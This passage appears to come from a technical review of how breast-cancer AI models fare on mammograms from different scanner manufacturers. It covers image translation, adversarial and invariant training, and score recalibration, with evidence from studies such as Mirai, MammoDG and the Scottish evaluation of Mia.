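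The harm from an altered lesion depends on where the developer uses the translator. If it prepares images in the clinic, the AI can't find a cancer that the translator has erased, although a radiologist reading the original still might. If it prepares labelled training images, an image whose cancer has been erased keeps its "cancer" label, which pushes the network to learn some other cue. In contrastive training, if the translator erases a mass, the mammograms with and without it become a positive pair, which teaches the network to ignore masses. Later training on real images can undo some of that, and the MSVCL+ results suggest that any damage was limited. However, Li and colleagues trained their translators on unannotated images, so they could not have balanced the lesions without further labelling.

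A developer can reduce the risk by sampling both collections so that they have the same share of cancers, with lesions of similar size and type. Leaving cancers out of both is a poor alternative, because the translator would then be used on tumours without having been trained on any. In the MRI experiment, even a translator trained on paired images, without a discriminator, handled tumours badly when its training images contained none. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a loss that penalises changes inside areas a radiologist has marked as lesions.

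### Evidence that lesions survive

An image translator can erase some cancers even when its images look realistic, its cycle loss is low and the average AUC rises. A better test would compare translated images with real ones from the target machine, using the same women or a phantom with masses and specks at known positions. Where neither is available, researchers can insert a simulated lesion into a healthy mammogram and translate the image with and without it. The difference between the two translated images should show the lesion with its original position, shape and contrast. Repeating this with smaller and fainter lesions would show at what size and contrast the translator starts to lose them.

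Translators also need testing on images of real cancers. Radiologists who don't know which images are translated could mark lesions on originals and translations, and so could a detector trained only on real images from the target manufacturer. The marks must be compared lesion by lesion, and healthy images must be included to catch lesions the translator adds. The test must also include many lesions, because even if none of 300 disappeared, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 1%. The result should hold when the translator is retrained several times and when the share of cancer in the target collection used for training is changed.

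The checks available for scanner counterfactuals fall well short of this. Roschewitz and colleagues report almost no error when they "change" an image to the machine it came from, but their formula guarantees this result because the two predictions cancel. They also report a small error after translating an image to another machine and back, but a signal hidden in the translated image could produce the same result. Their mammograms are 224 by 192 pixels, with each pixel covering roughly 1 mm of breast, so a half-millimetre speck of calcium is too small to show up even before translation.

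## Training features that do not depend on the machine

A developer can avoid the risk of erasing lesions by changing how the network learns instead of altering the images. The network computes its score from its internal features, so if those features contain no information about the machine, the score can't depend on the machine.

### The adversary and one training step

Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which receives the features and guesses which machine took the image. Write x for an image, y for its cancer label and s for its machine. Let f be the part of the cancer network that computes features, c its final layer and d the discriminator. The objective is

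min over f and c, max over d: L_cancer(c(f(x)), y) − λ L_machine(d(f(x)), s).

Each L is a loss, which is low when the predictions are good. Training adjusts d to lower L_machine and f to raise it, so the discriminator gets better at recognising the machine while the features become less useful for recognising it. The constant λ sets how much raising L_machine counts relative to predicting cancer.

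In the version with gradient reversal, one training step goes as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of images from both machines and computes their features.
2. The discriminator guesses the machine, and the software adjusts d to make L_machine smaller.
3. The final layer predicts cancer for the images that have labels, and the software adjusts c to make L_cancer smaller.
4. The software changes each weight θ in f to θ − η(∂L_cancer/∂θ − λ ∂L_machine/∂θ), where η is the step size.

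Suppose one weight responds to a fine texture that occurs both in tumours and in one machine's noise. Raising the weight lowers the cancer loss at a rate of 0.2 and the machine loss at a rate of 0.5, so the bracket in step 4 equals −0.2 + 0.5λ. This is negative when λ = 0.1, so training raises the weight. When λ = 1 it is positive, and training lowers the weight, which makes the machine harder to identify but also loses some evidence of cancer.

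The method's main attraction is that training can include images from a new machine before anyone has a diagnosis for them, because the machine's name comes from the file header. But defeating one discriminator doesn't prove that the features contain no information about the machine, because a different probe might still identify it. Other cues can also remain, which may be why the Galician network still failed on balanced machines after Zufiria and colleagues trained it against such a discriminator.

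### From Hologic to Siemens

Van Vugt, Marchiori and colleagues (2018) ran an early test on mammograms in *Vendor-independent soft tissue lesion detection*. They used 5,009 exams from Hologic and Siemens machines, with 1,731 malignant lesions confirmed by biopsy. An older program marked about 15 suspicious spots in each image, and a network classified a small patch around each spot. They trained the network on Hologic patches and then adapted it to Siemens images with three adversarial methods. The best of these, WDGRL, replaces the discriminator's prediction with an estimate of the distance between the Hologic and Siemens features.

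They also varied how they drew the Siemens patches. In one version, they balanced malignant and benign patches using pseudo-labels, the network's own predictions, refreshed every 200 steps. In another, they also knew which Siemens exams contained a cancer, though not where it was. They drew patches only from those exams and treated the four most suspicious patches in each as malignant. The table gives sensitivity on Siemens images at three rates of false marks per image.

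| Training | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic only | 28% | 30% | 46% |
| WDGRL, no balancing | 28% | 32% | 48% |
| WDGRL, pseudo-labels | 26% | 37% | 53% |
| WDGRL, pseudo-labels and exam labels | 32% | 38% | 56% |
| Fine-tuned on 44 labelled Siemens lesions | 32% | 40% | 57% |

Adversarial training alone added at most 2 points. Most of the gain came with balancing, and the best version needed a diagnosis for every Siemens exam. Ordinary fine-tuning on 44 outlined lesions did at least as well. An English screening service would find 44 cancers in about 4,900 exams.

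These are averages over three training runs. Van Vugt and colleagues don't report how many lesions the Siemens test set contained. If there were 100, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 50% would extend about 10 points either way, which is more than most of the differences in the table.

Training was also unstable. Switching to another common optimiser made WDGRL's results vary much more between runs. Two of the methods were very sensitive to how often the discriminator was updated relative to the feature extractor, and training failed to converge if one got far ahead of the other. The team describes no separate set of Siemens images for choosing these settings. If they used the test results to choose them, the gains are somewhat inflated. Either way, adaptation used images from the Siemens machines, so the methods were not tested on unseen machines.

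### Unequal prevalence and the error bound

There is a simple reason why balancing matters. Suppose a model flags the same share r of exams at two sources, where the prevalences are p₁ and p₂. Let e₁ and e₂ be its error rates, meaning the share of all exams it gets wrong. At either source, write FP for healthy women flagged and FN for cancers missed, both as shares of all exams. Then

r − p = FP − FN.

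The error rate is FP + FN, which can't be smaller than the difference between the two. So e₁ ≥ |r − p₁| and e₂ ≥ |r − p₂|. The distance from p₁ to r plus the distance from r to p₂ is at least the distance from p₁ to p₂, which gives

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

If the features have the same distribution at both sources, any final layer with a shared threshold will flag the same share of exams at each. The bound therefore applies no matter how good the classifier is.

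In the American and British test sets that Tsue and colleagues used, prevalence was 0.9% and 31.4%. If a model flagged the same share of exams in both countries, its error rates in the two countries would have to add up to at least 30.5 points. For example, 1,000 exams from each country would include 9 American cancers and 314 British ones. A model that flags 9 exams in each country misses at least 305 British cancers, and one that flags 314 in each raises at least 305 false alarms in America. A model that flags 100 in each misses at least 214 British cancers and flags at least 91 American exams without cancer, for a total of at least 305 errors.

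The bound concerns errors at a shared threshold and doesn't limit the AUC within each country. A model could rank every cancer above every non-cancer within each country and still produce identical score distributions if each woman's score were her percentile among women from her own country. But a healthy American woman at the 90th percentile would then get the same score as a British woman at the 90th percentile who has cancer. The score would still depend on the country, but in the opposite direction from the original shortcut.

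The limit is mild for two ordinary screening clinics. If they have 9 and 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the error rates at the two clinics must add up to at least 0.4 percentage points. For the diagnostic and screening exams at Washington University, with cancer rates of 10.2% and 0.9%, the minimum is 9.3 points.

Balancing cancers and non-cancers within each source makes the prevalences equal, so the bound drops to zero during training. The pseudo-labels approximately balanced the Siemens patches. Equal prevalence doesn't guarantee a good match, because a discriminator that compares only the overall mix of features can't detect when cancers from one machine line up with healthy breasts from the other.

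### Matching within cancers and within non-cancers

Conditional matching compares like with like. It requires cancers to have the same distribution of features on every machine, and non-cancers likewise:

P(f(x) | y, s) is the same for every s, separately for y = 1 and y = 0.

Sensitivity t and false-positive rate u are then equal on both machines, but the share of exams flagged is tp + u(1 − p), which changes with the prevalence p. With t = 80% and u = 5%, the model would flag about 285 of the 1,000 British exams and 57 of the American ones. A perfect model, with t = 1 and u = 0, would flag exactly the women with cancer in both countries. The bound no longer applies, because it holds only when the model flags the same share of exams everywhere.

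In practice, the developer gives the discriminator the cancer label along with the features. The discriminator can then predict "British" for a cancer from the label alone, so training penalises the features only for information about the machine that the label does not provide.

To match cancers with cancers and non-cancers with non-cancers across machines, the developer needs confirmed examples of both from every machine, and a newly installed machine has none. Predicted labels can stand in for real ones, but if the network misses some cancers on the new machine, training will match those cancers to healthy breasts and teach the network to keep missing them.

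Conditional matching also assumes that cancers from different machines are similar. If one machine images women with symptoms, the tumours it records may be larger, and a feature that measures size will help identify the machine. Training would then suppress that feature, even though it is a real sign of disease.

### Mirai and two Hologic machines

Mirai, which predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years, is the best-known mammography model to use conditional adversarial training. Yala, Mikhael and colleagues trained it on 210,819 exams from Massachusetts General Hospital (*Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, 2021). According to MIT's *Robust artificial intelligence tools to predict future cancer*, ordinary training had produced inconsistent predictions before and after a single hospital changed machines.

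The team trained a classifier to identify the machine from Mirai's risk predictions. Its AUC was 0.76 without the adversarial step and 0.50, equivalent to guessing, with it. This tests the output that a clinic would use, unlike a probe on internal features. If the two machines' scores had differed only by a uniform shift, an AUC of 0.76 would correspond to a shift of about one standard deviation.

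Both machines were Hologic models, the older Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions. In the training data, cancer followed 2.5% of exams on the older machine and 2.4% on the newer one. Knowing the machine would have barely helped a network predict cancer, so the original difference in scores probably came from how the images looked rather than from a learned shortcut. The error bound would also have been close to zero. Mirai therefore shows that an adversary can remove a shift between two machines seen in training, but it doesn't test the harder case, where cancer prevalence differs between machines.

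The team couldn't train the whole network against the discriminator because the network didn't converge when they included the image encoder, the part that reads each view. Instead, they trained the encoder normally, froze it, and then trained the later layers against the discriminator. The encoder's own features may still reveal which machine took the image.

Mirai's scores were also more consistent across hospitals than those of a plainer model, roughly Mirai's image encoder trained alone. Yala and colleagues chose each model's threshold in Massachusetts so that it did not flag about 85% of women without a future cancer. At its threshold, the plainer model flagged almost nobody in the Swedish and Taiwanese test sets, and found only 0.6% and 2.2% of future cancers. Mirai found 26.0% and 37.4%. The plainer model still ranked women reasonably well, with a five-year AUC of 0.71 in Sweden, so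 its scores had mostly shifted down. All these images came from Hologic machines. Mirai also combines the four views and predicts risk for each year, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the adversary.

### Mirai on other manufacturers' machines

Yala and colleagues say they did not test Mirai on unseen machines. A 2022 validation covered 128,793 mammograms from seven hospitals in five countries, according to *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk*, but most of those images also came from Hologic machines.

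*Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* (Avendano, Marino and colleagues, 2024) tested Mirai on 3,110 Mexican women. The C-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for when each cancer appeared, was 0.63 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.70) on Hologic images and 0.55 (0.41 to 0.69) on images from the Italian manufacturer IMS. Only 11 of the women imaged on IMS machines developed cancer, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

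Mirai's cutoff score for the highest-risk tenth of women was 0.033 on Hologic images and 0.017 on IMS images. The lower IMS scores may have been correct rather than a shift caused by the machine, because cancer was less common in the IMS group (1.6% against 2.7%) and the number of cancers in both groups was close to the number Mirai predicted.

A much larger test, *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, covered four risk models, including Mirai. It used 112,621 British exams from Philips and GE machines, with 1,225 subsequent cancers. Three of the models had similar AUCs on both manufacturers' images. The fourth had an AUC of 0.62 on Philips and 0.68 on GE. The study doesn't identify the model behind each result, by agreement with the companies involved.

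The exception may well be Mirai. *DL risk scores flag interval cancers in breast screening* describes an evaluation of Mirai on British screening exams from the same two manufacturers, with higher AUCs on GE images for the second and third years. It also gives the share of interval cancers among the women with the highest scores:

| Women with the highest scores | Mirai | The exception | The other three models |
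|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 7.6% to 12.9% |
| Top 5% | 14.5% | 14.6% | 22.2% to 30.1% |
| Top 10% | 26.1% | 27.0% | 34.1% to 42.2% |
| Top 20% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 47.7% to 59.3% |

If the match is right, Mirai, which was trained to ignore the machine, was the only one of the four models whose accuracy clearly differed between machines. Two of the others were trained on images from several mammography systems, but they differ from Mirai in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that varied data works better than adversarial training. AuntMinnie's *Mirai outperforms Tyrer-Cuzick in breast cancer prediction* reports a conference study in which Mirai's two-year AUC also differed significantly between machine types (p = 0.002).

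Such a result would not be surprising, because adversarial training removes only the differences present in the training data. Two Hologic models share a detector material and a pixel size, so a network trained on them does not learn to ignore the effects of a photon-counting Philips detector on the image.

### MammoDG

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MammoDG*, leave out the discriminator and alter the statistics of the features directly. Inside the network, each image produces a set of feature maps. For a map F with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network computes

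F̃ = (F − μ) / σ.

This resembles per-image normalisation, but it acts on features such as edges and textures, so it can remove differences that rescaling the pixels can't. It can also discard signs of disease. The network therefore learns which parts of the discarded information, F − F̃, help predict cancer, and adds those back.

During training, the MixStyle method also gives each image a blend of its own statistics and another image's:

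Mixing the feature statistics of images from different machines during training can make a network depend less on the machine. Let F be a feature map from one image, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let μ′ and σ′ be the mean and standard deviation of the corresponding feature map from an image taken on another machine. The network trains on F′ = σ_mix × (F − μ) / σ + μ_mix, where μ_mix = mμ + (1 − m)μ′, σ_mix = mσ + (1 − m)σ′, and m is a weight between 0 and 1.

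Here μ′ and σ′ belong to the other image and m is a random number between 0 and 1. A contrastive loss then pulls the most suspicious part of each malignant image towards its own altered version and away from the most suspicious parts of benign images.

The team trained on scanned film from CBIS-DDSM, GE images from the Chinese collection CMMD, and Hologic images from the British TOMMY trial. They describe two test sets as unseen. The table compares their model with a plain two-view network and with MSVCL, an earlier form of the style-transfer method by Li and colleagues.

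| Test set | Manufacturer | Cancers | Plain network | MSVCL | MammoDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOMMY, other patients | Hologic | 394 | 0.699 | 0.692 | 0.729 |
| INbreast | Siemens | 46 | 0.662 | 0.765 | 0.789 |

The first test set comes from the same trial and manufacturer as some of the training images, so only INbreast tests the model on a new manufacturer. INbreast has 46 cancers and 125 benign cases, so the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.79 extends roughly 0.08 either way. The lead over MSVCL is well within that margin.

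A bigger problem is that Yang and colleagues trained for 50 rounds and kept the version that did best on the "unseen" sets. A hospital with a new machine couldn't do this without labelled cancers from that machine. The absolute AUCs are therefore too high, though the comparison between methods is less affected if every method had the same advantage.

A second experiment, which used only film and GE images for training, suggests that the method's benefit comes mainly from its normalisation part. Without the module that normalises features and combines the two views, the AUC on INbreast was 0.701. Adding the normalisation part, including the step that restores useful information, raised it to 0.836, and adding the rest of the module changed it little (0.829). The full model did better here than in the main experiment, where it was also trained on Hologic images. That could be chance, but it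 is a reason not to read much into small differences on this test set.

### Penalties across sites

Two other methods divide the training data into environments, such as hospitals or manufacturers, and penalise a network that behaves differently across them. Neither method uses a discriminator or alters features. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises only the average loss over all the training data. R_e(Φ) denotes the average loss of a network Φ in environment e.

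Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment. Its practical form multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and checks whether changing w would help:

minimise Σₑ [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

If the network is overconfident at one hospital, shrinking its outputs would lower the loss there. The derivative of that loss with respect to the output scale is then nonzero, which adds a penalty to the training objective.

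Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) penalises unequal losses instead:

minimise Σₑ R_e(Φ) + λ Var(R_e(Φ)).

Suppose a network has losses of 0.2 at one hospital and 0.4 at another. The sum is 0.6 and the variance is 0.01. A second network has a loss of 0.35 at both, so its sum is 0.7 and its variance is zero. When λ is above 10, the second network has the lower VREx objective, although its average loss is higher.

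Both penalties work poorly when prevalence differs. A network that ignored the images and always predicted the local prevalence would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.05 on the American screening exams and 0.62 on the British ones. Cancer is rarer in the American exams, so the average loss there is low before the network has learned anything. VREx would push a network to reduce this gap, which has nothing to do with how well it reads mammograms. IRM has a related problem because the same shadow in a breast can mean an 81% chance of cancer in the British training data and 8% in the American data, so no single classifier working from the breast alone is best in both.

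| Method | What has to match | What it needs | If prevalence differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Features overall | Unlabelled images from each machine | Error bound applies |
| Conditional adversary | Features within cancers and within non-cancers | Cancer labels from each machine | No conflict |
| IRM | Best final classifier | Cancer labels from each training site | Conflict |
| VREx | Average loss | Cancer labels from each training site | Conflict |

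Sampling the same ratio of cancers to non-cancers at every site removes the conflict, as long as every site has both.

### Five collections and two held-out sites

In *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*, Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025) compared both penalties with ordinary training. They treated each public dataset as an environment and trained on CBIS-DDSM and EMBED from the United States, INbreast and BCDR from Portugal, and BMCD from Cyprus. They used CDD-CESM from Egypt and CSAW-CC from Sweden only for testing. The table gives AUCs on these two test sets for two networks, ResNet34 and the newer ConvNeXt-tiny.

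| Training | Egypt, ResNet34 | Egypt, ConvNeXt | Sweden, ResNet34 | Sweden, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully tuned | 0.740 | 0.832 | 0.664 | 0.727 |
| Ordinary, as IRM with λ = 0 | 0.652 | 0.798 | 0.549 | 0.669 |
| IRM | 0.436 | 0.709 | 0.495 | 0.580 |
| VREx | 0.672 | 0.785 | 0.628 | 0.596 |

Fully tuned ordinary training had the highest AUC in every column, and IRM had the lowest. On the Swedish images, the ResNet34 trained with IRM ranked exams no better than chance, yet it had the highest accuracy of the four, 99.0%. Nearly all the Swedish images were free of cancer, so a model can reach that accuracy by flagging almost nothing.

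The second row is the fairer comparison for the penalties, because it uses the IRM set-up with the penalty switched off. VREx did better than this baseline at both sites with ResNet34 and worse at both with ConvNeXt. The two versions of ordinary training differ by up to 0.115, which is more than most of the differences between VREx and the second row. How carefully the team tuned each method evidently mattered at least as much as the penalty. The team describes only the first version as fully optimised, and doesn't say how it chose λ or give confidence intervals.

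Vo and colleagues attribute IRM's poor results to underfitting, caused by a penalty that is hard to optimise. The mix of labels may also have contributed. Every case in CBIS-DDSM has a marked mass or calcification, while EMBED includes ordinary screening exams, so cancer prevalence could have differed between environments. Vo and colleagues don't report how many cancers each environment had.

They conclude that developers should collect data from as many countries as possible. Their results are consistent with that but don't test it, because every model trained on the same five datasets. A test would compare models trained on one, two, three and five datasets. The held-out sites were new hospitals, but their scanners didn't necessarily come from new manufacturers. The Swedish images come from the same Karolinska cohort that supplied Mirai's Swedish test set, which was all Hologic, and most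 of EMBED is Hologic as well.

### Choosing settings without the new machine

All these methods have a setting like λ, and its best value depends on data the developer is not supposed to have. To choose it without that data, a developer with labelled cancers from Hologic, GE, Siemens and Fujifilm could set Fujifilm aside for the final test. The developer would then train with each of the other three left out in turn, choose the value that works best on the omitted manufacturers, and retrain on all three. Ordinary training should get the same amount of tuning.

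None of the four studies that trained these models did this, and only the MammoDG experiment tested a new manufacturer. The later Mirai validations covered three new manufacturers but did not compare Mirai with a version trained without the adversary. So there is no good evidence yet that any of these methods beats ordinary training on varied images when the manufacturer is new.

A convincing test would need many more cancers than INbreast has. Narrowing the confidence interval around the AUC from ±0.08 to ±0.03 would take about 360 cancers from the new manufacturer and proportionally more non-cancers. A developer with that many cancers could also train on some of them. In the Siemens experiment, training on 44 labelled lesions was enough to match the best adversarial method.

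## Score shifts between machines and how thresholds are reset

A developer can retrain a model for a new machine, but a hospital that has bought a finished product usually can't. It can ask for a different threshold instead. A new threshold is enough only if the model still ranks women well on the new machine, and the Hologic-trained density network that Hickman and colleagues tested on GE images did not. For commercial cancer detectors, the main problem seems to be shifted scores, and the clearest case comes from Scotland.

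### A software update in Scotland

In the Scottish study, de Vries and colleagues ran Mia, a commercial product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening exams from NHS Grampian dating from 2016 to 2019. Radiologists had already read the exams, so Mia's output did not affect anyone's care. All the exams came from five machines of the same model, Hologic's Selenia Dimensions.

Mia's AUC was 0.95 (95% interval 0.94 to 0.96) for cancers found at screening. But at the developer's preset threshold of 0.1117, on a scale from 0 to 1, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

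Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's, and calibrated it on an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. The researchers therefore gave the company 16,204 exams, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and the company used them to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938.

At this threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped partway through the study on four of the five machines, on different dates. Image headers showed that each jump coincided with an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The update included several enhancements that may have changed how the processed images looked.

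| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader, monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader, sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader, specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The machines were updated at different times, which makes this a good natural experiment. Mia did not change during the study, and a change in the local population would not have coincided with each machine's update. The human readers also recalled about as many women as before, so suspicious findings had not suddenly become more common.

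If Mia's scores were normally distributed, a rise in flagged exams from about 11% to about 31% would mean that scores shifted upward by roughly 0.75 standard deviations. Because only 18% of the exams came after the update, the pooling formula given earlier yields a loss of only about 0.01 in the AUC for the whole study. Anyone checking only that AUC would have missed the update.

The update explains only part of the 47.7%. Even if Mia had flagged every exam made with version 1.8, it would still have had to flag at least 36% of those made with version 1.7 to reach that total. The developer's threshold was therefore far too low for these machines even before the update, probably because the Selenia Dimensions produces different images from the older model.

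Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. Version 1.8 exams included few cancers, so the researchers supplied 35 more from one of the updated machines. They tested the new thresholds on 45,444 exams that the company had not used for calibration:

| | Preset threshold | One threshold per software version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
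| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% (298 of 303) | 91.4% (277 of 303) | 86.1% (261 of 303) |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

With the new thresholds, Mia missed 21 more cancers but gave 16,012 fewer healthy women a false alarm. Its recall rate of 13.0% is still too high for it to decide alone, since the British programme accepts less than 9% after two readers and arbitration. The company recommends using Mia alongside a human reader.

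### Three machines in Switzerland

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared manufacturers within one Swiss screening programme in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran iCAD's ProFound AI 3.1, which gives each exam a score up to 100, on 22,673 exams from six sites in the canton of St. Gallen. The cancers in the table below are those found at screening and those diagnosed within a year of a negative screen.

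| | Siemens Inspiration | GE Pristina | Philips MicroDose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, all exams | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at a common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
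| Sensitivity at own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Scores were much lower on the Philips machines, for women with and without cancer. Of the 16 screen-detected cancers that fell below the common threshold, 12 were on Philips exams. Separate thresholds reduced the share of all exams flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers flagged from 109 to 111 of 130.

Blum and colleagues conclude that performance on the Philips machines was poor even with a separate threshold, and suggest that a programme might have to stop using the AI on such a machine. Their figures allow a more favorable reading. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values gives an estimate of the AUC:

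AUC = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity)] / √2 ).

At the common threshold, this gives an AUC of 0.93 for each of the three machines. The model may therefore have ranked women about equally well on all three, and most of the problem on Philips may have come from where the threshold fell. But with only 35 cancers, the true AUC on Philips could easily be 0.06 lower.

The separate thresholds did not fully correct the shift either. The researchers chose each one to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. At this programme's cancer rate, that means treating one more cancer found as equal to about 170 false alarms. The index also depends heavily on the scores of a few cancers. The resulting Philips threshold flagged a smaller share of exams than the thresholds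 for the other machines. Under the same normality assumption, a lower threshold that flagged 13% of Philips exams, as on Siemens, would have found roughly 29 of the 35 cancers instead of 27.

The researchers chose and tested thresholds on the same exams because there were too few cancers to split the exams in half. This makes the results look better than they would on new exams. The rise in sensitivity on Philips from 65.7% to 77.1% comes from four more detected cancers, and the 95% intervals (48% to 81% and 60% to 90%) overlap widely. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* acknowledges the same weakness in its thresholds, which also came from the exams used to evaluate them.

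The difference in scores between machines is much better established than the sensitivities, because it is based on thousands of exams. It persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether it was a woman's first screen. The adjusted mean score was 6.4 on Philips, 15.8 on GE and 16.6 on Siemens. But each site used only one machine at a time, so positioning or other local habits could have contributed. One site changed its machine during the study, and comparing its scores before and after the change would help separate the machine's effect from the site's.

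### Studies that found stable performance

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) reached a much more reassuring conclusion than the Scottish study did about the same product, in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. They tested Mia 2.0 (the Scottish team used 2.0.1) on 275,900 exams from three British centres and one in Hungary, with each centre's exams coming from a different manufacturer's machines. At preset thresholds, Mia's specificity without a human reader was 89.2% on Hologic, 89.6% on GE and 89.9% on Siemens. It was 96.1% on the IMS machines in Hungary, but the human first reader's specificity was also fairly high there.

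The two studies agree quite well once the Scottish thresholds are reset. Mia then flagged 91% of screen-detected cancers in Scotland, with a specificity of 88%. In the larger study, it flagged 88% of screen-detected cancers, with a specificity of about 90% at the British centres. Mia evidently ranked exams about equally well in both studies, so the high Scottish recall rate came mainly from a threshold that didn't suit the machines.

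The reason the preset thresholds worked in one place and failed in the other is less certain. Sharma and colleagues say that the developer set the "pre-defined decision thresholds" using other women's exams. If the developer set a separate threshold for each manufacturer or centre, the study shows that Mia works after someone has calibrated it for the machines in use. A hospital with an uncalibrated machine would still face the problem seen in Scotland.

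The larger study could also have missed temporary shifts, because its main results are averages over ten years. If an update raised the recall rate from 10% to 30% for a tenth of a centre's exams, the centre's average would rise only to 12%. Kheiron employees co-authored both studies, though academic data scientists evaluated Mia's results in the Scottish one.

Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, tested Transpara 1.6.0, which scores exams from 1 to 10, on 17,777 exams from one European institution. The AUCs for Siemens and Hologic exams were almost equal, and the researchers conclude that the product's accuracy does not depend on the machine. But the median score was 5.83 on Siemens and 4.86 on Hologic. At a shared threshold of 10, sensitivity was 90.1% on Siemens and 81.8% on Hologic.

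The difference in sensitivity could be chance, since only 33 of the cancers were on Hologic exams. The difference in false alarms is too large to be chance, at 13.6% of healthy women on Siemens and 10.3% on Hologic. The researchers suggest that the unequal numbers of exams may explain why the medians differed, but unequal group sizes don't by themselves make medians differ. A small score shift of about 0.17 standard deviations would explain the difference in false alarms. The shift after the Scottish update was more than four times as large.

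*Development of a deep learning-based automated diagnostic system (DLADS)* (Yamaguchi, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese model as almost equally accurate across manufacturers. The team randomly split 20,638 mammograms from 63 institutions, so the test images came from the same institutions and kinds of machine as the training images. The reported AUCs ranged from 0.793 on GE machines to 0.906 on Canon machines, which had only 28 test mammograms.

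Each of these AUCs equals the average of the sensitivity and specificity at the model's single cut-off, which is what you get by calculating an AUC from yes-or-no answers instead of scores, so it doesn't measure ranking in the usual way. Such an average can hide a score shift between machines. Sensitivity was 73.6% and specificity 91.6% on Siemens, compared with 85.5% and 73.1% on GE. The averages are 0.83 and 0.79, but the model raised false alarms on 8% of the cancer-free Siemens mammograms and 27% of the GE ones. Benign lesions may explain part of this gap, because about a third of the cancer-free mammograms showed them and the proportion could have differed between machines.

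The share of cancer-free exams flagged at a fixed threshold shows how these studies differ:

| Study | How the threshold was set | Cancer-free exams flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish study, Mia | By the developer, before testing on this machine model | Hologic 47% |
| Blum and colleagues, ProFound AI | On the study's own exams, all machines together | Siemens 23%, GE 22%, Philips 5% |
| Sharma and colleagues, Mia | By the developer, on other women's exams | Hologic 11%, GE 10%, Siemens 10%, IMS 4% |
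| Riveira-Martin and colleagues, Transpara | On the product's calibrated scale | Siemens 14%, Hologic 10% |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues (single mammograms) | By the developers, through repeated trials | Siemens 8%, Hologic 16%, Fujifilm 17%, GE 27% |

Training coverage explains some of the pattern. Transpara was trained on images from both manufacturers in its test, and its scores shifted little. ProFound AI was trained mostly on Siemens, GE and Hologic images, according to an iCAD executive, and the Philips machines were the exception. But Mia was trained on Hologic images and still produced far too many recalls in Scotland, so including a manufacturer in the training data doesn't rule out a shift. The machine model and its software version also matter.

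### Aligning scores by rank

Giving each machine its own threshold corrects the flags, but the same score still means different things on different machines. In the Swiss data, a score of 23 puts a Philips exam in the top 5% but a Siemens exam only in the top quarter. A radiologist who reads exams from both machines might dismiss a suspicious Philips exam because its score looks low.

Score alignment changes the scores instead. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, use quantile mapping, which is the histogram matching described earlier, applied to AI scores in place of greys. It needs no diagnoses, only scores from the machine on which the developer set the threshold (the reference set) and from recent exams on the new machine. The software replaces a score s on the new machine with

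s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)),

where F(s) is the share of a machine's exams scoring s or lower.

In Switzerland, the quartiles of the scores were 2, 3 and 6 on Philips machines and 4, 10 and 21 on Siemens machines. Matching the quartiles changes a Philips score of 3 to 10 and a 6 to 21. The method draws a straight line between known points, so with only these quartiles a 5 would become 10 + (5 − 3) × (21 − 10)/(6 − 3), or about 17. In practice it would use many more points. The exams stay in the same order, so the AUC on that machine doesn't change.

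Roschewitz and colleagues trained a network on an enriched British dataset and chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on Hologic exams. They then tested the network on Siemens, GE and IMS exams. The AUC held up on all three, but sensitivity and specificity diverged, and alignment largely restored the balance. Alignment raised the Youden index from 0.30 to 0.65 on IMS exams. The index stayed at about 0.60 on Siemens exams and 0.64 on GE exams, because alignment traded sensitivity against specificity without increasing their sum.

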